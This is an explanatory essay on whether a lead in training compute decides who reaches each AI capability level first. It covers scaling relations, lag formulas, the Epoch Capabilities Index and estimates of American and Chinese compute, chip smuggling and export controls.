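# Does a lead in training compute decide who reaches each AI capability level first?

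## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies train their models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The computing power used is called compute, and over the past decade or so, models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Many people infer that the lab or country with more training compute will reach each new level of capability earlier. If that is right, it should be possible to say how many months or years sooner a lab or country with a given compute advantage will reach each level.

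If compute decides who reaches each AI capability level first, the short lag between American and Chinese models needs explaining. American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, or more, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio between the two countries at about 16 to 1. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023.

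### How training turns compute into capability

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and has it guess each next one. After every batch of guesses, the training software shifts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Later training, or post-training, makes this text predictor useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. The Chinese company Z.ai pretrained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 28.5 trillion tokens and then used RL, according to the news article *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

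Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%. A count of pretraining operations used to capture most of what went into a model, but it no longer does for these two labs.

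Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the software calculates how to adjust the parameters. So a model that uses 40 billion parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

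More compute makes models better in a fairly regular way. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe general performance as something that "predictably improves" with it. The regularity is roughly logarithmic, so that multiplying compute by a given factor adds a given amount of capability:

capability ≈ a + b × log10(training compute)

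Suppose b is ten points on some scale. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP then adds ten points and takes an extra 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The next ten points take an extra 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ten after that take an extra 9 × 10^26. One plausible explanation is that a model learns common language patterns early, and what remains is rare facts and subtle patterns, so each further improvement takes much more text and a bigger network to store what the text contains. The formula is based on observed results, and nobody has derived it from first principles.

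The straight line also doesn't hold for any single test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores trace a rough S-curve as compute grows. Scores stay near zero while the test is too hard, rise steeply through the middle and flatten near 100%. One would expect this pattern if an underlying ability grew steadily and passed through the range the test can detect.

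If the logarithmic account is right, the size of a lab's capability lead depends on the ratio between its training compute and its rival's, not on the difference. A lab with ten times its rival's compute is b points ahead whether the two are training at 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP or at 10^27 and 10^26. This is why people often describe a compute lead as a ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

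Capability also depends on methods and data. DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable than the original GPT-4 but took about a fifth of the FLOP to train. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab with 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute as a rival with 5 × 10^25 FLOP if its methods are five times as efficient as the rival's.

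### Three things people call a compute lead

"Compute lead" can mean a lead in the operations used in one training run, in a lab's total compute (for experiments, training and serving customers) or in a country's whole stock of chips. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Suppose country A owns 100 units of AI chips, spread over a dozen companies, and its biggest lab holds 10 of them. Country B owns only 20 but has gathered 12 into one national project, which therefore has more compute than A's biggest lab. A's lab still does the larger training run, because it puts 4 units on its next big model for three months. B's project uses most of its chips for experiments and for serving users, and puts 2 units on its own model for the same three months.

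| What one counts | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock of chips | 100 | 20 | A, by 5 to 1 |
| Total compute of the biggest lab | 10 | 12 | B, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Chips on the biggest training run | 4 | 2 | A, by 2 to 1 |

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, held only about 15% of the world's advanced compute at the time of the analysis, while OpenAI held 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group argues that the amount concentrated in a single project is what counts, so China could catch up, or even pull ahead, by pooling its chips better than the United States does.

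Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mainly uses a lab's total compute budget instead, since most of that compute goes to experiments, which produce better methods. Its tenfold gap is between companies' budgets, while the 16 to 1 gap from 80,000 Hours is between countries, so the two figures don't estimate the same quantity. Because data on total budgets are scarce, analysts often use training compute, which they can estimate for each model, even when their argument depends on total compute.

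### Levels, leads and lags

A capability level is a standard of performance, such as a particular score on an agreed scale. The frontier is the highest level any model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between one developer reaching a level and another reaching it later, and the same interval is the first developer's lead. "Reaches" usually means "releases a model that reaches", because release dates are public, but the real date can be earlier. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

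A follower's lag at any moment can be measured backward or forward, and the two measures can give quite different numbers. Suppose a leader reaches level P on 1 January and the harder level Q on 1 July, while a follower reaches P on 1 July and Q on 1 March of the next year. On 1 July, the backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which is six months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is eight months. Nobody can know the forward-looking lag on 1 July. It is known the following March, when the follower reaches Q and the backward-looking lag is eight months.

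The two lags are equal if the follower stays a constant distance behind, and the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower is falling further behind. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag was about five months. The forward-looking lag, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the date when Chinese trend lines would match it, was nine to eleven months. Most published lags are backward-looking, because forward-looking lags are forecasts.

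### Putting models on one scale

All of this presupposes some way of deciding that two models are at the same level. Single benchmarks are poor at it. Frontier models outgrow them within a few years or even months, and two models often have no benchmark in common. The scale that most studies of the lag rely on is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a formula from educational testing, where examiners face the similar problem of comparing students who sat different papers:

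expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating two models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

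A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that together best reproduce the known scores. These scores form a grid with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, and most of its cells are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the cells. Models with scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, which makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The current version covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

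The fit does not determine the scale, since adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. On Epoch AI's data, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the seven points between GPT-5 and a score of 157 correspond to about six months of frontier progress. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 has a 90% interval about five points wide, or roughly four months, which is not much smaller than the lags in dispute.

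The ECI is fitted only to benchmark scores, not to release dates or training compute. If it were fitted to those too, using it to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular.

The obvious alternative is to pick some good benchmarks and average them. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does this with nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). An average like this is easy to understand, and the company runs the tests under identical conditions. But people choose the weights, and ten points gained on an easy test can count as much as ten on a hard one. The measured lag also depends on which index is used. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index of July 2026, but about five months behind on the ECI. The blogger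 thinks that the average tracks everyday usefulness, with more than half its weight at the time on agent tasks and short coding problems, and that the ECI is closer to general capability. That seems fair, although someone who cares mostly about coding could reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis figure.

The ECI also has weaknesses. It reduces each model's abilities to a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so their true lag may be somewhat longer than the measured one.

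### Why governments care about the number

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. Sastry and colleagues explain that chips are attractive to control because they are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and because a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Whether the restrictions achieve much depends on how much delay a larger compute ratio causes.

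The same number bears on proposals to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. The forward-looking lag is the relevant one here. In the invented timeline above, a leader that stopped work on 1 July would have had eight months, not six, before the follower caught up, provided the follower kept up its pace without newer models from the leader to learn from.

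## The argument that more compute means arriving first

How far ahead of others a compute lead puts a developer in time depends on how fast the cost of reaching a given capability level falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from price falls like this one and work out who reaches new capabilities first.

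### Cheaper for everyone, including the leader

In their model, a developer invests a sum of money i. The price performance of hardware, f_h, turns the money into a compute budget b, and the efficiency of the algorithms, f_a, turns the budget into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy or the error in predicting the next token. Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and the same amount of compute yields better performance. Chips for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet.

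On a graph of performance against investment, this progress moves the whole curve. A fixed level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Cheaper training need not wipe out the leader's advantage, because the leader's budget also buys more performance.

Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million for training a model. Training a model with some new capability would cost $2 billion today, and that cost falls by a factor of four each year. The biggest spender can afford it after six months, the middle one after about 26 months and the smallest after about 46. All three eventually get the capability, but by the time the middle developer does, the biggest spender can train a model that would have cost $20 billion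 at the start.

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, on which it reportedly spent up to $100 million.

Pilz and colleagues add that useful capabilities can appear fairly suddenly as performance rises. Small language models can barely produce a coherent sentence, but somewhat better ones can run a chatbot. While only the leader is past such a threshold, no other developer has the new capability, even if the leader's measured advantage is small.

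The basic model assumes that every developer gets the same improvements in hardware and methods, has enough training data, and uses only models it trained itself. It also assumes that performance has no ceiling and that spending stays constant. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their advantage.

### What a ratio is worth in months

The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. Say that a developer reaches a capability level once it has enough effective compute. The leader has R times the follower's training compute, their methods are equally good, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of G each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when growth has multiplied its own effective compute by R. That takes t years, where G^t = R, so:

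lag in years = ln R / ln G

If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then on a logarithmic scale the follower is ln R behind and advances by ln G a year. It therefore reaches the leader's current level in ln R / ln G years. The exact relation between effective compute and capability doesn't affect this delay, as long as more effective compute always means more capability.

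For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold, then G = 12, and a tenfold lead in training compute puts a developer 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years ahead, or about 11 months. If methods did not improve, G would be 4 and the same tenfold lead would put the developer about 20 months ahead. Faster shared progress therefore shortens the lead in time. The ratio of effective compute between leader and follower stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner.

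These growth rates are round numbers, but they are close to published ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, also use fivefold and combine it with an estimate of 2.8-fold a year for improvements in methods. Multiplying the two rates gives G = 14 and a lag of 10 or 11 months for a tenfold ratio.

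Training compute may not keep growing that fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year while methods kept improving threefold a year, the time lead from a tenfold compute advantage would lengthen to nearly 14 months, even though the ratio had not changed.

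Progress in methods would probably slow as well, because finding better methods takes experiments, which take compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation from the economics of innovation, in which progress in methods depends on the compute spent on research and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. In such a model, the long-run logarithmic growth rate of methods is proportional to that of research compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, progress in methods would slow from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. G would drop from 12 to about 3.5, and a tenfold ratio would give a lead of 22 months, compared with 15 if methods were unaffected.

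The formula also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. When they don't, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level depends on the leader's growth, while the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level depends on the follower's. For example, if the leader has G = 14 and the follower never raises its spending, the follower's effective compute still grows about 3.9-fold a year, through better methods (2.8-fold) and cheaper hardware (1.4-fold, in Gundlach and colleagues' figures). With a tenfold ratio today, the leader was at the follower's current level 10 or 11 months ago, but the follower needs 20 months to reach the leader's current level. A year from now the ratio will be about 36.

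### A follower that gets more from its compute

Suppose now that the follower's training is E times as efficient as the leader's. The effective ratio is then R/E, and the lag becomes:

lag in years = ln(R/E) / ln G

With R = 10, E = 4 and G = 12, it is about 4.4 months instead of 11. The fourfold advantage saves 6.7 months, and it would save the same 6.7 months at any compute ratio. This table gives the lag in months for several ratios, again with illustrative growth rates:

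| Training compute ratio | G = 4, E = 1 | G = 12, E = 1 | G = 12, E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 24.0 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 22.2 | 15.5 |

The 13.4 months for a compute ratio of 16 is close to the think tank Institute for Progress's estimate of about 13 months for the United States and China, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The negative number means that the developer with less compute would be ahead.

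Only a one-sided advantage counts towards E. Epoch AI points out that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A lab with less compute could gain an advantage by inventing better methods than its rivals, copying theirs, or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour labs with less compute much, since labs with more compute run more experiments, pay researchers more and can copy too. It tentatively guesses that training on rivals' outputs narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it, so E = 4 is at least plausible.

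How large the advantage can get also depends on its source. A lab with better methods of its own can overtake the leader, as in the top right cell of the table. A lab that gets its advantage by copying the leader has less left to copy as it gets closer, so its E can't be treated as a constant.

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If G = 12, E would have to be about 2.3 to explain that lag at a compute ratio of 10, and about 3.8 at a ratio of 16. If G = 4, E would have to be about 4.5 at a ratio of 10 and 7 at a ratio of 16. Much of the disagreement about how well Chinese labs use their compute (E) could therefore be a disagreement about how fast everyone is progressing (G).

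### Is a factor of ten worth one to two years?

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to a lead of about one to two years. He doesn't derive this rule of thumb, but we can use the formula to calculate the growth it implies. With R = 10, a one-year lag requires G = 10, and a two-year lag requires G = √10, or about 3.2.

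The one-year end implies a G close to the illustrative 12. The two-year end looks too long because it implies G = 3.2, which is less than Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute alone, without counting better methods. Two years would be more plausible if the follower had to find its own methods, but Alexander thinks most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen.

However, Alexander also expresses the advantage as half a generation to a full generation of models, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Those two came out 29 months apart, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only about three times as much as GPT-4. On that estimate, training compute grew about 1.6-fold a year, far below the industry's fivefold trend. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this gives G = 4.8 and a lag of 17 or 18 months,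 in the middle of Alexander's range. His rule is therefore defensible if growth is measured by OpenAI's main models, but its lag is somewhat long if growth is measured by the industry's largest training runs.

Converting ratios to time also makes his policy argument easier to judge. He estimates that the AI safety laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of a training run, which would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. By his rule, America would lose three to six days of its lead. Selling China enough advanced chips to reduce the ratio to two would shrink the lead from 12–24 months to about 4–7 months.

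### When the assumptions fail

Of the argument's assumptions, equal access to methods has weakened the most. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it published almost none of this information for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues observe that methods increasingly spread through leaks, parallel discovery and researchers who change employers. If methods improve threefold a year and reach the follower six months late, the leader's training is about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. With a tenfold compute ratio and G = 12, this increases the follower's lag from 11 months to nearly 14.

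In the extreme case, nothing leaks and each side relies on its own experiments, so the follower repeats the leader's progress after a delay. If compute grows fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 20 months to build up the amount the leader has today. Only then can it have done the research behind the leader's present methods, so full secrecy lengthens the lag from 11 months to 20.

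*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long rivals could keep to an agreement to restrain AI, includes the same relationship. In its main example, a follower that learns nothing from the leader needs half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. If Chinese labs have a tenth of American labs' compute and trail by about seven months, they are presumably learning a good deal from them. If the leader stops, the follower in the model catches up partly by learning methods the leader already has. It must then close the rest of the gap through its own research, which is slower with less compute.

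More compute also gives less of an advantage when performance is near its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so no amount of compute could put a developer far ahead on that task today. Gundlach and colleagues argue that something similar will happen to language models, because there is a limit to how much they can learn about predicting human text. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. With the paper's main parameters, the difference in their models' prediction error grows to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and close to 0.01 after twenty.

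But in this example the lag in time keeps growing. The $1,000 developer is about 1.6 years behind when the difference in error peaks and 4.8 years behind after a decade, and it still reaches every level later. After that peak, the difference between the two models' scores shrinks, but whether that makes the lead worthless depends on what people want from the models.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, work out when the gap closes. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap eventually closes, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. A capability index that rises linearly with log(compute), as the ECI roughly does, grows much faster than that, so the gap persists.

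Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares how often it is right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and cheap models will get close. The other wants the agent to take on the longest possible jobs, where the bigger model keeps its advantage. Even the first engineer might still value a bigger model when accuracy is high, because a model that is right 99% of the time fails half as often as one that is right 98% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this halving takes about 90 times the training compute.

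A shortage of data can limit how much a lead in compute helps. Much of the growth in training compute has gone into processing more text. If the leader and the follower have both used all the good text they can find, the leader can spend its extra compute on a bigger model or on rereading the same text, but either probably helps less than new text would. A tenfold lead in compute would then have the effect of a smaller one. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026 if the growth in training data continued, but note that better methods also let models learn more from the same data. A developer with good data that nobody else has could stay ahead of a rival with more chips.

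R is also easy to get wrong, because it should compare the compute used for particular models rather than national totals. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that export controls affect individual training runs less easily than an entire ecosystem. In the invented example of countries A and B, A had five times as many chips but used only twice as many on its biggest training run. With G = 12, the national ratio predicts a lead of nearly eight months, and the training ratio predicts just over three. The national ratio still matters for experiments, but it overstates the head start of any single model.

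A new kind of training can make a compute lead an even less reliable guide to who arrives first, because the old relation between compute and capability stops applying. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the frontier has improved more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models, which gain only 6 ECI points a year. When a method like this is new, nobody has used much compute on it, and knowing that it works may matter more than having ten times the chips. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed OpenAI within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

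This doesn't necessarily favour labs with less compute. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed reasoning models and most of the other major innovations behind today's language models. The formula leaves out that more total compute may well help a lab find the next method first. It also leaves out the time it takes to copy a method. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

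Finally, capability rises smoothly in the formula but reaches the public in separate releases, weeks or months apart. Suppose a leader releases models on 1 January and 1 July, and a follower two months behind releases one on 1 May. The follower's model matches what the leader could have released on 1 March, so it is better than the leader's January model and remains the best public model until 1 July.

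When one top lab has twice the training compute of another, release timing can easily decide which is first, because a twofold advantage amounts to a lead of only about three months when G = 12. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, but no model since has held it for much more than three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later.

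## Counts of computing power in labs and countries

Published estimates put American compute at about 5 to 16 times China's. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the highest estimate implies a Chinese lag five to six months longer than the lowest does. Much of the disagreement arises because analysts counted different things.

### National stocks of chips

The lowest figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, or 5 to 1. The group points out that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up the performance of 500 large clusters of AI chips by country, gives the same split. This agreement only slightly strengthens the estimate. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), Epoch AI's cluster data cover perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the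 Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. A count by location also excludes from China's total the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Newer estimates start from chip sales and count in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made and rented, and gets 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total is about 20 million. If the United States could use all the rest, it would have about 6 times as much compute as China, with an interval of 3 to 10 times. A colleague's estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve China's models, came to nearly the same total, though ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten.

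The comparison between large US companies and China depends heavily on which chips go into the Chinese total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 14 million H100e. The table compares this with ChinaTalk's figures for China, adding one source of chips at a time.

| Chinese compute included | Running total, million H100e | American advantage |
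|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD imports, and Huawei's chips | 1.2 | 12 to 1 |
| Add chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.4 | 10 to 1 |
| Add smuggled chips | 1.8 | 8 to 1 |
| Add chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 5 to 1 |

These ratios are slightly low because the 14 million H100e total excludes other American owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI. But some of the chips that Chinese companies rent belong to the five American companies. If all the rented chips did, subtracting them from the American side would reduce the last ratio to about 4.6 to 1.

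Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses the narrowest of these definitions and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figure of about an eighth is consistent with this because it includes smuggled and rented chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. One scales up known cases of diverted chips to account for undetected ones, and the other is based on the number of grey-market sellers and how much each sells. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. Adding only smuggled chips to the first row of the table gives an American advantage of between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1.

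Rented chips are even more uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e, and doubts that Chinese labs can use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That doubt seems misplaced, because a run entirely inside a Malaysian data centre doesn't depend on a fast connection to China. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers from Beijing who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Rented compute therefore belongs in the ratio, at least until the American rental limits of November 2026.

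Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Chinese chips probably deliver less than their rated speed suggests because, as Epoch AI notes, their software is unstable and poorly documented. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is more useful than its rated speed suggests. It has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, so the roughly 1.5 million that China bought add only 224,000 H100e to the total. But it has fast memory, which matters most when a model is generating text, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 for serving users.

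### New chips against the existing stock

Ratios based on chip production are much larger. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 that put US production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a newer Nvidia chip) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, which implies a ratio between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1. The two countries differ far less in the computing power they can use, because China gets so many American chips.

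Trade policy can greatly change how many new chips each country gets. The Institute for Progress estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China if there were no American exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A. Such changes soon affect each country's total stock, because if chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the most recent year accounts for about 60% of all the compute ever sold. At that rate, a country that started with 7 times as many chips as its rival and received 31 times as many new ones would have about 13 times as many in total a year later.

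The gap between countries seems to be widening. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports from the same research that the American share was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

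The Institute for Progress puts the US advantage over China at about 8 to 1 for the end of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* uses a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 for 2027 if enforcement doesn't get stricter. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Even the count of chips in China is so uncertain that the two estimates are effectively the same.

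### From countries to labs

The Institute for Progress also estimates that, at the end of 2026, the five largest American labs have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese labs. Its estimate of the national ratio is 8 to 1, so the five American labs' share of US compute is about a quarter larger than the five Chinese labs' share of China's.

The highest estimate, 16 to 1, is also a comparison between labs. ChinaTalk attributes it to the Institute for Progress and describes it as the ratio of the compute available to each country's top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same number as the ratio between the two countries, which looks like a mistake because no national count that includes rented chips comes close to that.

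It is less clear why one comparison of labs gives 10 to 1 and the other 16 to 1, but a likely reason is that they include different labs. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large technology companies with cloud businesses and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller, so a list with more of the smaller companies gives a higher ratio.

Finding out how much compute a lab can use is harder than finding out who owns the chips. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute from Google and Amazon. These suppliers may not rent out all their compute, so ownership records don't show how much each lab can use.

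Labs can also be compared by their spending on compute. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as the combined total of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), or more than 20 times their average. OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are not among China's largest chip buyers, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between Anthropic and the best-equipped Chinese lab.

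Price differences can make the gap in compute larger than the gap in spending. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls have made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies pay the lower price, a lab that spends ten times as much as a Chinese rival gets 16 times the compute.

### What labs use their compute for

Most of a lab's compute goes to experiments. These include small training runs that test a new method, larger ones that check whether the method still works at scale, and many attempts that fail. Epoch AI finds that even labs with little compute, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more on experiments than on the final training runs for the models they release.

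Serving users also uses a lot of compute. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, everything other than pretraining and post-training made up 28% in early 2024 and was projected to reach 38% by late 2026. Much of that is presumably for serving. The breakdown is compatible with Epoch AI's finding about experiments, because a reinforcement learning experiment can count as post-training in SemiAnalysis's breakdown and as research in Epoch's.

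The size of a single run is therefore a poor measure of a lab's position. Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute and uses 55 for experiments, 10 for its next model's final run and 35 for serving. A rival has 10 units and uses 5 for experiments, 4 for the final run and 1 for serving. The leader has ten times the compute and can run eleven times as many experiments, but its final run is only 2.5 times as large. The rival's next model could be quite good, but if the leader's experiments produce better methods, the rival will have to find or copy them to keep up. The rival also can't serve nearly as many people, though releasing open-weight models can partly solve this, since other companies can run them for users.

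A lab can also put more compute into a training run by running it for longer. Half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time, but if that stretches a three-month run to six months, the lab finishes the model three months later. A comparison of training compute doesn't show this delay.

A lab well behind in total compute may still try to train a very large model. According to The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters in August 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion, according to industry estimates. These parameter counts don't establish that the two training runs use the same amount of compute, or that ByteDance can run as many experiments as Anthropic.

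### The largest training runs

One of the better comparisons of single models is between DeepSeek-R1 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times its estimate for R1. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. In April 2026 it guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had not changed much.

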